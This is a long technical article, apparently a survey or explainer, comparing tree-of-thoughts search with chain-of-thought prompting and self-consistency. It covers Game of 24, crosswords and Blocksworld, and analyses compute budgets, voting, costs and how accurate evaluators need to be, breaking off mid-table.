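| Stage | Proposal calls | Candidates | Judgements | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | 8 | 24 | 25 |
| Level 2 | 5 | 40 | 120 | 125 |
| Level 3 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 65 |
| Writing the equation | 1 | | | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 68 | 204 | 216 |

Almost all the calls go to judging. The total also depends on how calls are counted. If the program requests all three judgements of a state at once, the 204 judgements take 68 requests and the whole search takes 80. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 109.1 queries per game for a tree search with a breadth of five, but elsewhere refers to several hundred.

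A conventional program could solve the puzzle almost instantly without a model, by trying every combination. The puzzle is still useful for testing how well a model guides a search.

### Going back

The search above never backtracks, although people often describe tree of thoughts as a method that lets a model do so. Sharon points out that a search of this kind can't return to a state it has dropped. Keeping five states makes failure less likely, but the search would still have failed if the only good opening had ranked sixth.

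Depth-first search does backtrack, and the original method used it for crosswords with five rows and five columns. Suppose 1 Across has the clue "Smell", 2 Across is "Boat moved with paddles" and 1 Down is "Worn round the neck". The search might go like this:

1. The model proposes AROMA for 1 Across. This makes 1 Down begin with A. The evaluator considers that possible, since ASCOT would fit, and the program goes on.
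2. For 2 Across the model proposes CANOE. Now 1 Down begins with AC. The evaluator answers "impossible", so the program removes CANOE.
3. The program tries the next proposal, KAYAK. Now 1 Down begins with AK, which is also impossible.
4. No proposals are left for 2 Across, so the program goes back a level, removes AROMA and tries SCENT.
5. With CANOE below it, SCENT makes 1 Down begin with SC. SCARF fits, and the search continues.

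In the pseudocode, step 4 is the inner loop running out of thoughts and returning to the loop that called it, so the model doesn't have to notice that AROMA was a mistake or remember that SCENT was the alternative. Its "impossible" verdicts must be right, though, because one mistake about an obscure word can cut off the correct solution.

### Chains as very thin trees

Simpler prompting methods are what is left of this algorithm when most of its settings are at their minimum.

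| Method | Thoughts on a path | Where it branches | When judging happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | One, the whole answer | Nowhere | Never |
| Chain of thought | Several | Nowhere | Never |
| Self-consistency | Several | At the start, into m chains | At the end, by counting answers |
| Tree of thoughts | Several | After every thought | After every thought |

With k = 1 and b = 1, the program generates one candidate at each step and keeps it, so the evaluator has no effect. If each call also includes all the text so far, sampling the steps one call at a time gives the same probabilities as sampling the whole chain in one call, by the product formula for p(y | x). Self-consistency branches once and then runs every chain to its end, even those that began badly. Best of k does the same, but uses a perfect checker instead of a vote.

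### The same thing in the language of search

Computer scientists studied searches like these for decades before language models existed. Sharon translates tree of thoughts into their vocabulary:

| Classical search | Tree of thoughts | In the Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| State | The problem and all thoughts so far | The steps written, which determine the numbers left |
| Successor function | The proposer | A list of possible operations |
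| Path cost, g | Often zero, or the number of thoughts | The same for all states on one level |
| Heuristic, h | The evaluator's score | The sum of three judgements |
| Goal test | A program, a simulator or the model | Whether the equation is valid and equals 24 |
| Pruning | Keeping the best b, or those above a threshold | Keeping five |

The proposer differs from a classical planner's successor function, which returns every legal move and gives the same result each time. It returns only a few moves, which vary from call to call, and some may be illegal. If the proposer never returns a move needed for the solution, the search will fail however good the evaluator is.

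The heuristic differs even more. In classical search, h estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal, for example the number of moves. The algorithm A* always extends the state with the lowest

f = g + h

where g is the cost so far. If h never overestimates, A\* is certain to find a cheapest solution. The evaluator in a tree of thoughts normally scores the chance of success, so higher is better and the score is not a distance. Adding it to g would make no sense. Sharon suggests converting it first, for instance to −log h, which at least makes low numbers good. But this doesn't restore the guarantee, because nothing stops the model from being too pessimistic about a good state.

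An evaluator can also estimate distance directly. In Sharon's Blocksworld example, A starts on B and B on C, and the goal is to have C on B. Here one thought both picks up a block and puts it down. After two moves, A is on the table with B on top of it. The model proposes three next moves:

| Proposed third move | Result | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put A on C | Illegal, since B is on A | | | |
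| Put C on B | Goal reached | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Put B on the table | Model estimates one more move | 3 | 1 | 4 |

A validator removes the first proposal, the search picks the second because it has the lowest f, and a simulator confirms that it meets the goal. The model's distance estimate can be wrong, but the simulator rejects any illegal plan.

The tree-search implementations that Sharon surveys take h from learned scores or from the probabilities that the language model assigns to its own text. None calculates it from an explicit model of the problem, as conventional planners do. Levin tree search, for example, ranks each state by its depth divided by the probability of the path leading to it, so it needs no separate evaluator. This avoids many model calls, but it relies on the language model giving better paths higher probabilities. Wang and colleagues found little sign of this when they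 tried to weight the votes in self-consistency.

### Trees inside one prompt

Running a tree-of-thoughts search takes code and many model calls. Dave Hulbert noted that anyone can get a chain of thought from ChatGPT with one sentence, and in his project Tree-of-Thought Prompting he explored whether a tree could be as easy to get. His prompt tells the model to imagine three experts answering a question. Each expert writes down one step and shares it with the group before they all go on to the next, and any expert who realizes they have made a mistake leaves.

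This single-prompt tree has no outside program to run the search. The model writes all three experts' contributions as one text, so each step depends on the earlier ones and the experts are not independent samples. An expert leaves only if the model writes that it does. By the definitions used so far, this is zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting with a longer instruction than "Let's think step by step".

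Algorithm of Thoughts, the method of Sel and colleagues, also uses a single query for the Game of 24, but its examples show the model a search, including the failed attempts that ordinary chain-of-thought examples leave out. The example for 8, 6, 4 and 4 tries several first operations. After 8 − 6 = 2, it lists the results that each further step could give with the remaining numbers, 4, 4 and 2. It drops several of these before it reaches 4 + 2 = 6 and then 6 × 4 = 24. The prompt has five such examples, based on searches that the researchers wrote down as they solved puzzles themselves.

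GPT-4 imitated this well enough to solve 71% of the games, about as many as the outside tree search in the same comparison. It also visited fewer states than the conventional depth-first search on which the researchers had modelled the examples. When the examples were longer and contained more failed attempts, GPT-4 searched for longer before it answered.

GPT-4's errors show what the outside program normally handles. In 9% of games, GPT-4 ran out of tokens before finding a solution. In 3% it found one but kept searching, and in 4% it had the right steps but wrote the final equation incorrectly. A program would have stopped at the solution and could have assembled the equation from the steps.

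Sel and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 900 examples. Training on ordinary chains of thought raised its score from 3% to 12%, while training on written-out searches raised it from 3% to 63%. A model can therefore learn to search within its own text through fine-tuning, even when, as here, prompting alone had not worked.

### One name for different procedures

Many later papers report results for "tree of thought" without running the original kind of search. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for a three-experts prompt for judging whether a speech transcript shows signs of dementia. They describe it as a tree of breadth 3 and depth 2, because three experts each write up to two steps. They cite the original method, but one of their two prompts follows Hulbert's closely.

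They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged speakers who were impaired with the share of impaired speakers whom the model flagged. Llama 8B scored 0.63 with unspecified experts and 0.71 with named specialists such as a speech-language pathologist. The researchers attributed the gain to the experts' roles, but the prompts also differ in other ways. One asks for an open-ended discussion until the experts reach an answer, while the other asks each expert for one or two steps. The size of the gain over plain prompting is also unclear, since the paper gives Llama 8B's starting score as 0.55 in one place and 0.65 in another.

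Mahmood, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Reasoning with Tree-of-Thoughts for Bengali Math Word Problems*, told models to write out Path 1, Path 2 and Path 3 and then choose a final answer. This is more like self-consistency with three chains than a search, except that the model can copy from earlier paths when it writes later ones. GPT-OSS-120B solved 88 of 100 problems this way, one more than in its best chain-of-thought result. The chain-of-thought prompts contained between one and seven solved examples and the tree prompt contained none, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tree format.

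In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 models whether an automated car should overtake a cyclist where the road markings forbid it. Their tree prompt asks for the benefits and risks of two given branches, staying behind and overtaking, so the model doesn't propose its own. They scored the models by agreement with driving experts, most of whom had favoured overtaking when the road was empty. When a car was approaching and the model could explain itself at any length, GPT-4.1 chose to overtake in 93% of runs with the tree prompt and 30% with a chain-of-thought prompt. When they limited the explanation to a few sentences, it never chose to overtake with either prompt.

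| Procedure | Where the branches come from | What removes a branch | Calls per question | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search on the Game of 24 | The model, when the program asks | The program, using the model's scores | About 100 | Correct equations |
| Sel and colleagues | The model, imitating written searches | The model, as it writes | 1 | Correct equations |
| Taherinezhad and colleagues | Three imagined experts | An expert withdrawing, in one of two prompts | 1 | F1 for impairment |
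| Mahmood and colleagues | The model, as three full solutions | Nothing until the final choice | 1 | Correct final answers |
| Suryana and colleagues | The researchers, who fix two options | Nothing until the final choice | 1 | Agreement with experts |

Averaging these results would not estimate the effect of any one method. The first procedure uses about a hundred times as many calls as the others, and a rise in F1 can't be added to a change in how often a car overtakes. Searches that use an outside program also differ from one another. Sharon's survey includes one for Blocksworld in which the model itself tracks where the blocks are, and another that uses a simulator.

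Pooling can also lead to wrong conclusions about models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48% with a direct prompt and 31% with the three-path prompt, and Mahmood and colleagues conclude that smaller models lack the capacity for tree-based reasoning. But their prompt required three complete solutions and a choice among them within 1,024 tokens, so some answers may have been cut off. They did not test the same model with an outside program that prompts it for one short step at a time.

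## How much did tree search raise scores, and how much of that was extra computation?

In May 2023 the Princeton group reported the first experiments with tree of thoughts. GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of Game of 24 puzzles with a chain of thought and 74% with a tree search. But the tree search used far more computation on each puzzle. A model that gets a hundred tries will usually beat the same model with one try, so we can't tell from these two scores how much the search itself helped.

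### The three original tasks

The group chose tasks that GPT-4 did badly on with ordinary prompts. For the Game of 24, they used 100 fairly hard puzzles, numbers 901 to 1,000 on a list ordered by difficulty. According to a dataset page on Hugging Face, people solve 80 to 90% of puzzles at about this level, in roughly 10 to 15 seconds.

The direct and chain-of-thought prompts each contained five solved examples. The researchers sampled 100 answers per puzzle with each prompt and averaged the results. They used the same 100 chains for self-consistency.

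| Method | Puzzles solved by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency with 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Tree search keeping one state (b = 1) | 45% |
| Tree search keeping five states (b = 5) | 74% |

Chain-of-thought prompting scored slightly lower than direct prompting, so writing out the steps did not help here. Tree search that kept only one state at each step scored far higher, but it chose that state from several proposals, whereas a single chain involves no such selection.

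The second task was 20 small crosswords, each with ten clues. GPT-4 got 14% of the words right with a direct prompt, 15.6% with a chain of thought and 60% with a depth-first tree search, which completed four of the 20 grids. The code and logs that Yao (2023) published as *tree of thought llm* show that the search used much more computation than the direct prompt. It could visit up to 100 partly filled grids per puzzle. At each new one, the program asked GPT-4 for eight lists of candidate words and had it judge every clue with at least two letters filled in. The direct prompt asked for one finished grid at a time, and 200 such grids cost 84 cents in total. The group didn't try giving the simpler prompts a similar amount of computation on the crosswords, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 44-point gain over chain of thought came from searching.

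In the third task, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of the sentences. In the tree search, GPT-4 wrote five plans, voted on them, wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. GPT-4 also rated the coherence of each method's passages from 1 to 10. The average was 6.19 for direct prompting, 6.93 for chain-of-thought prompting, in which GPT-4 planned before writing, and 7.56 for tree search.

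The same model chose the passages and graded them, which could favour the tree. Some of the researchers therefore compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain's in 21, and found the other 38 similar. Chance would not easily explain that difference, but it is much smaller than the difference in the puzzle results. Having GPT-4 revise its direct answer for up to five rounds was simpler and did as well on GPT-4's ratings, raising the average to 7.67.

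The group also tried a small tree on 100 questions from each of two standard sets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 51% with a direct prompt, 86% with a chain and 90% with the tree. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the scores were 73%, 82% and 83%. The tree therefore got four more questions right than the chain on GSM8K and one more on StrategyQA. There was little room for improvement on GSM8K, and the researchers thought missing knowledge was the main obstacle on StrategyQA.

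### Which of five answers counts?

A search that keeps five states can end with five different equations. Yao's code calculates the average correctness of these final candidates and the share of puzzles on which at least one of them is correct. It doesn't calculate the share of puzzles on which GPT-4's final answer was right, so the 74% is not that share. According to the notes that come with the code, a rerun scored 69% instead of 74% because of randomness in GPT-4's sampling. It is unclear from the notes which of the two measures the 69% is.

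It is almost certainly the second. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on the same 100 puzzles with GPT-4's June 2023 version and reported several measures. (This is a different Wang from the one who introduced self-consistency.) For the chains, the top answer is the one that won the vote.

| Method | Top answer correct | Any answer correct | Average over all answers |
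|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chains | 17% | 56% | 7.6% |
| Tree, b = 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Tree, b = 3 | 77% | 77% | 49% |
| Tree, b = 5 | 74% | 76% | 40% |

Counting a problem as solved if any candidate answer is right adds only two points to the score of the tree with five states, because its top answer was usually right in those cases. The average across its candidates is far lower, at 40%, because the extra candidates are often wrong. The choice of measure makes a very large difference for the chains. Comparing the tree's 74% with the 9% for self-consistency in the original experiment therefore mixes two measures, although the tree would have scored higher on either one.

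Keeping more states helped less when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment. Going from one state to five added nine points, compared with 29 in the original, and three states did slightly better than five. With 100 puzzles, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the differences among 69%, 74% and 77% could be due to chance. The difference between the one-state scores, 45% in the original and 65% in the repeat, is harder to explain by chance, and the newer version of GPT-4 may account for some of it.

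### One tree or a hundred chains

The Princeton group tested the effect of extra attempts on the Game of 24. They counted a puzzle as solved if any of 100 chains was correct, and GPT-4 solved 49%. This best-of-k measure assumes a perfect checker, which would be unrealistic for many tasks, but here a few lines of code can check whether an equation uses the right numbers and equals 24. Anyone who wanted solutions could therefore sample 100 chains and keep any correct one.

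The costs were roughly comparable, depending on what one counts. GPT-4 generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle in the tree search and 6,700 in 100 chains. Yet the tree cost $0.74 and the chains $0.47. At the time OpenAI charged 6 cents for 1,000 generated tokens and 3 cents for 1,000 prompt tokens. The tree's generated tokens come to 33 cents, and the remaining 41 cents would pay for about 13,700 prompt tokens. (The published cost table lists only 1,400, which would make the total 37 cents, so it has probably lost a zero.)

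| Per puzzle | 100 chains | One tree, b = 5 | Tree relative to chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 6,700 | 5,500 | 0.8 times |
| Prompt tokens | 2,200 | about 13,700 | 6 times |
| All tokens | 8,900 | about 19,200 | 2.2 times |
| Cost | $0.47 | $0.74 | 1.6 times |
| Any answer correct | 49% | 74% | |

Prompts account for the difference in cost. A program can request many chains from one prompt and pay for that prompt once, but a tree search needs a new prompt for every new state, and each one repeats the instructions and worked examples. Costs also vary between implementations. Wang and colleagues' tree search cost $159.87 for the 100 puzzles, or $1.60 each, more than twice the original figure.

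The tree generated slightly fewer tokens than the 100 chains but used more than twice as many in total. Matching that total would take about 216 chains. To match the tree's score, the additional 116 would have to solve 25 of the 51 puzzles that none of the first 100 solved, which seems unlikely. Wang and colleagues found that with GPT-4 on this game, the other methods' scores levelled off early, while the tree stayed well ahead whether computation was measured in queries or tokens.

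If each chain had a 4% chance of solving any given puzzle, 100 chains would solve 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ = 98% of the puzzles. They solved half as many, so the 4% must be an average over puzzles that GPT-4 solves fairly often and others that it almost never solves in one pass. Sampling more chains does little for the second group, which is why the success rate levels off.

With a checker, extra attempts account for a large part of the original gain. Going from one chain to the best of 100 raised the score from 4% to 49%, and switching to the tree added another 25 points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment, the same steps raised the score from 7.6% to 56% and then to 76%. Without a checker, a vote over 100 chains scored only 9% in the first experiment and 17% in the second, so nearly all of the tree's advantage remained even when the chains generated a similar number of tokens.

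### Why a vote gets so little from a hundred chains

A majority vote can lose a correct answer that is sitting among the samples. Wang and colleagues worked out when this happens. In the simplest case, a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each chain is right with probability p. With an odd number n of independent chains, the vote is right if more than half of them are:

P(vote is right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

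C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k chains are right. As n grows, the share of correct votes approaches p, so the probability that the vote is right goes to 1 if p is above one half and to 0 if p is below it. It approaches that limit quickly when p is close to 0 or 1 and slowly when p is near one half. The last column below is for an invented test in which p is 0.6 on 70% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest.

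| Chains | Vote right if p = 0.6 | Vote right if p = 0.4 | Score on the mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 57% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% | 63% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 69% |

The score on the mixed test rises smoothly towards 70%, the share of questions on which the right answer is the more likely one. The overall score doesn't show that the vote is getting worse on the other 30%. With a perfect checker, the score on the same test would approach 100%, because even at p = 0.4 a correct answer soon appears.

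The right answer wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, which can be less than half when there are many possible wrong answers. Extra samples only make the vote more likely to return whatever answer the model produces most often.

Wang and colleagues found both effects in real data. Answers that appeared more often among the samples were more likely to be correct, which is why voting usually helps. They then selected questions whose most common answer was wrong, and accuracy on those questions fell as they added samples.

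Voting is poorly suited to the Game of 24 because only a few percent of GPT-4's chains were correct, and different correct equations can split the vote. Voting still doubled the score of a single chain, which suggests that the wrong equations were scattered even more widely.

### Other elaborate methods on an equal budget

Tree of thoughts was one of many methods proposed in 2022 and 2023 that call a model several times to get a better answer. Wang and colleagues tested how much of the reported gains would remain if simpler methods could use the same amount of computation. They used 100 questions from each of five datasets: three of mathematics, one of common-sense questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. In the main comparison, they limited each method to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question.

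Two of the methods were debate between instances of a model and Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own attempt before trying again. Self-consistency beat both on four of the datasets and did about as well on HotpotQA. In most tests, it also beat or matched three methods that change how the model approaches a question, for instance by planning first or splitting it into easier parts. The exception was again HotpotQA, where planning first and then voting over the answers did better than voting over ordinary chains.

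In the debate experiments, six agents answered separately in the first round, so debate and self-consistency were the same procedure for the first six queries. From the second round, the agents saw the earlier answers, and accuracy rose more slowly than it did with fresh samples. The answers also became less varied with each round. Voting relies on agents making different mistakes, but agents that read each other's mistakes tend to repeat them. Later rounds also take more computation, because every agent has to read the whole conversation so far.

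Many authors have cited these results as a reason to doubt tree search. That goes further than the experiment, because Wang and colleagues tested the tree only on the Game of 24. With GPT-4 it won there by a wide margin. With GPT-3.5 they write that it lagged well behind self-consistency, and they recommend the simpler method for weaker models. Their detailed results don't fully support this:

| GPT-3.5 on the Game of 24 | Top answer correct | Any answer correct |
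|---|---|---|
| 100 chains | 4% | 46% |
| Tree, b = 5 | 25% | 35% |

Chains score 11 points higher than the tree if any correct answer among the samples counts, but the tree scores 21 points higher if the method must give a single answer, as self-consistency does. The advice to prefer chains with GPT-3.5 is sound for someone who has a checker to pick out a correct answer, though the advantage then comes from best-of-k sampling rather than from voting.

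### Calls, tokens, money and time

The result of a comparison can also change with the unit of the budget. Wang and colleagues considered these three:

- the number of queries, counting each sampled answer separately
- the total number of tokens, t = nᵢ + nₒ, where nᵢ counts prompt tokens and nₒ generated tokens
- the price, c = α₁nᵢ + α₂nₒ, where α₁ and α₂ are what the provider charges for each kind

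They prefer to measure computation in tokens rather than queries, because a single query can involve almost any amount of computation. To show why this matters, they built a method that packs four chains of thought into each response, so 15 queries to GPT-3.5 produce 60 chains. The method appears to beat self-consistency when accuracy is plotted against queries, but never does when accuracy is plotted against tokens, so the apparent improvement came entirely from longer responses.

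Token counts also have a weakness, because they treat reading a token and generating one as equal, while GPT-4's provider charged twice as much for generated tokens. This matters for tree search, in which the model reads many tokens and generates comparatively few. In the Game of 24, the tree used 2.2 times as many tokens as the chains but cost only 1.6 times as much.

The cost of tree search also depends on how it is engineered. In *Framework of Thoughts*, Fricke, Malberg and Groh (February 2026) ran a tree search with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on the same 100 puzzles and solved 63%. They then used 200 other puzzles to tune settings such as the number of states to keep, requiring that the tuned version cost no more than the original. The tuned version solved 66%. The three-puzzle difference could easily be luck, and the study has no chain-of-thought baseline, so it can't show how many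 puzzles GPT-4o would have solved for the same money without a tree.

Their cost measurements are more informative. These are averages for one puzzle, before tuning:

| How the program ran the search | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One call after another, no saved results | 782 seconds | 29.6 cents |
| One call after another, reusing saved results | 373 seconds | 16.1 cents |
| Calls in parallel, no saved results | 31 seconds | 29.6 cents |
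| Calls in parallel, reusing saved results | 22 seconds | 16.1 cents |

Running calls in parallel made the search 25 times faster but saved no money. Reusing results nearly halved the price, because the same few numbers recur and the program doesn't have to repeat calls for them. The saved results also carry over from one puzzle to the next, so the cost per puzzle depends partly on how many puzzles are in the test. A dollar comparison of a tree with these savings and chains without them would reflect the software as much as the method.

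### Searching with a fixed number of thoughts

If judging takes up much of a tree's budget, one remedy is to stop asking for judgements. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, tested this with Levin tree search, which needs no separate evaluator. The program always extends the state with the lowest

cost(s) = g(s) / π(s)

where g(s) is the number of thoughts so far and π(s) is the probability of the whole path, found by multiplying the probabilities of its thoughts. Suppose the model gives one first step a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49. The program extends the first, at a cost of 1/0.51 = 1.96. If that leads to two equally likely second steps, each has a cost of 2/(0.51 × 0.5) = 7.8. The other first step costs only 2.04, so the program tries it next. A depth-first search could stay in the first branch until it reached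 an answer, right or wrong.

The number of states the method extends before reaching a finished answer is guaranteed to be at most the smallest value of g/π among the finished answers in the tree it samples. Here g is the number of steps in an answer and π is the answer's probability. For a four-step answer whose steps each have probability 0.9, the limit is 4/0.9⁴, or about six states. If each step has probability 0.5, the limit rises to 64. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the finished answer is correct, and it is only useful when the model assigns a fairly high probability to some complete answer.

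Pendurkar and Sharon measured the budget in thoughts, counting one unit for each thought written and one for each judgement that required a separate call. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to compare Levin tree search with depth-first search on Blocksworld, PrOntoQA logic questions and sorting five numbers by swaps. In the table, the budget for each task was large enough for depth-first search to finish every problem.

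| Task | Levin tree search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 steps | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Blocksworld, 4 steps | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Blocksworld, 8 steps | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| Blocksworld, 12 steps | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| PrOntoQA | 70.4% | 49.0% |
| Sorting | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Levin tree search did at least as well as depth-first search in every setting, including those with three other small models, though most of the Blocksworld scores are low for both methods. The way computation was counted may have helped Levin tree search. On Blocksworld and PrOntoQA, a judgement and a new thought each counted as one unit, although a judgement is a yes-or-no answer and takes far less generation. To check this, the researchers repeated part of the comparison using a 3B Llama model, with a limit on seconds instead of thoughts. The results were similar overall, although depth-first search scored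 slightly higher at some intermediate limits on the two-step problems.

The best search setting also depended on the time budget. Levin tree search has a temperature setting that controls how strongly it favours the most likely paths. On four-step Blocksworld problems, a very low temperature gave 4.5% accuracy after five seconds, compared with 3.5 to 3.8% for moderate temperatures. After 20 seconds, the moderate temperatures had reached 10.5 to 12%, while the very low one had levelled off at about 8.5%.

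Pendurkar and Sharon compared only tree searches and did not test independent chains with the same number of thoughts. Their results therefore help with choosing a search for a small budget, but they don't show whether to use tree search with a small model at all.

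## When does searching a tree beat writing a chain?

Suppose a puzzle takes three steps, a model gets each step right with probability 0.4, and one wrong step ruins the solution. A single chain succeeds 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. At least one of five independent chains succeeds 1 − (1 − 0.064)⁵ = 28% of the time.

A tree search can instead use the same 15 steps to propose five options for the first step and keep one, then do the same for the second and third steps. The chance that at least one of five proposals is right is 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%. If the evaluator always keeps a right step when there is one, the search succeeds 0.922³ = 78% of the time. If it keeps a right step only 70% of the time, the search succeeds (0.7 × 0.922)³ = 27% of the time, slightly less often than the five chains.

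The tree does well with a good evaluator because it can combine a good first step from one attempt with a good second step from another. In a chain, a good first step doesn't help if a later step is wrong. But the tree relies on the evaluator three times, so the evaluator's errors compound.

The chains' 28% success rate assumes a perfect checker of finished answers. If the 70% evaluator also had to pick out the right chain, the chains would succeed only 20% of the time and the tree would do better. A poor evaluator therefore weakens the case for a tree most when a program can check a finished answer but a half-finished one is harder to judge, as in the Game of 24.

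The comparison also counts only the steps generated and leaves out the tree's 15 judgements. If a judgement took as much compute as a step, the tree would use the compute of ten chains, and at least one of ten chains succeeds 48% of the time. The calculation also treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which they rarely are. In the original Game of 24 experiment, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains had failed after the first step. The remaining 40% or so matches the 0.4 above, but only 4% of chains succeeded overall, so the chains that survived the first step must have got the last two right only about one time in ten.

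How much a tree can add depends on how hard the steps are. These figures use the same three steps, with a perfect checker for the chains and a perfect evaluator for the tree:

| Chance that a step is right | One chain | Best of five chains | Tree, five proposals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 4% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 28% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 70% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 97% | 99.9% |

When each step is right 80% of the time, at least one of five chains almost always reaches a solution, so searching a tree can barely improve the success rate.

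### Weak proposers and weak evaluators

Two studies tested the roles on the Game of 24 by replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role at a time. Wang and colleagues reported whether the top answer was correct and whether any final candidate was correct.

| Proposer | Evaluator | Yao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, top answer | Wang and colleagues, any answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% | 74% | 76% |
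| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 68% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% | 30% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 25% | 35% |

Using the weaker evaluator lowered the score by 4 to 10 points, while using the weaker proposer lowered it by about 40. The weaker evaluator also reduced the cost of running 100 puzzles from $159.87 to $33.53, because most of the calls in this search are evaluations.

The evaluator still has to be much better than chance. When Wang and colleagues discarded states at random, the top answer was never correct, and only 4% of puzzles had a correct answer among the candidates. A single chain did better in the same study, with 7.6% correct. This is probably because the proposer lists both good and bad operations and a random choice weights them equally, whereas a model writing a chain picks the step to which it assigns the highest probability.

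Asking for one judgement per state instead of three made little difference to the top answer, which was correct 73% of the time instead of 74%. Wang and colleagues write that it led to a significant drop, but only the average over all the candidates fell noticeably, from 40% to 35%.

The proposer mattered much more than the evaluator because no evaluator can make up for a good step that was never proposed. The search also keeps five states, so a good one can survive many of the evaluator's mistakes. Judging also gets easier as the numbers are used up, since with two left there are only six possible results to try.

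The proposer has more ways to go wrong. Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, classified the errors in their own tree searches on the game:

| Error rate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a valid operation | 23.6% | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| Wrote the wrong leftover numbers | 16.6% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| Wrote the final equation incorrectly | 19.0% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
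| Puzzles solved | 20% | 58% | 86% |

In the last column, the model chose two numbers before choosing an operation, and it built the final equation step by step. These changes raised GPT-4's score by 28 points without a better evaluator. Tree-search results on this game therefore depend partly on how carefully someone wrote the proposal prompt.

### What pruning and backtracking add

Yao and colleagues removed parts of the crossword search one at a time. They used 20 puzzles, so each completed grid adds five percentage points to the share solved.

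| Version of the search | Words correct | Grids completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| Full search, best state chosen by an oracle | 67.5% | 7 of 20 |
| No pruning | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |
| No backtracking | 20% | 1 of 20 |

Backtracking looks the most valuable, but the version without it ran for at most 20 steps, compared with 100 for the full search, so part of the 40-point drop may come from stopping earlier.

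The evaluator helped on average, but it rejected some correct grids because they contained rare words. For example, GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search reached the correct grid for four puzzles, including three that the full search could not solve within 100 steps. It returned only one of those four grids because the program always gave the deepest state it had explored as its final answer, and for the other three puzzles that state was a wrong grid.

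### How accurate does the evaluator have to be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, put a number on this. They call the evaluator a discriminator, and they gave the same one to three methods:

- Re-ranking samples several complete answers and returns the one with the highest score.
- Iterative correction revises an answer for up to ten rounds, guided by the scores.
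- Tree search builds the answer one step at a time.

CodeLlama-13B, a fairly small open model, wrote Python programs to solve school mathematics problems and SQL database queries to answer questions from two sets, Spider and Bird.

In the first experiment, the researchers simulated the evaluator. Their program compared each candidate with the correct answer to get a true score s, then returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. They varied τ to see how each method performed with an evaluator of known reliability.

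Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than both other methods at every τ up to 0.8, then improved sharply at 0.9 and began to beat them. Iterative correction usually did no better than re-ranking until the judge was perfect. Chen and colleagues conclude that tree search and iterative correction need a judge that is at least 90% accurate.

The 70% in the toy calculation is the chance of picking a right step from a group, whereas the 90% here is the chance of judging a single program correctly, so the two can't be compared directly. If one program in five is correct, the judge says yes or no to each, and ties are broken at random, a judge that is right 90% of the time picks the correct program 75% of the time. A judge that is right 80% of the time picks it only 55% of the time.

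The researchers then tried real models as judges. They measured how often a judge gave a correct program a higher score than a wrong one, where guessing would get 50%:

| Judge | Spider | Bird | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

Only GPT-4 Turbo scored above 90%, and only on school mathematics. The comparison is rough because this measure differs from τ. GPT-4 Turbo was too expensive for the full experiments, so no search used the one judge that might have been good enough.

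The tree search in this study differs from a tree of thoughts in that the generator completed each partial program before the judge scored it. Chen and colleagues had tried judging partial programs directly, which takes much less computation, but the models did this poorly. Completing every branch made the search 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods.

### Models as judges of their own answers

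A judge can be more than 90% accurate and still be useless. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether its answers to five sets of questions were correct. The last column gives the score, calculated from their figures, of a judge that approves every answer.

| Questions | Right answers approved | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of always saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99% | 16% | 94% | 93% |
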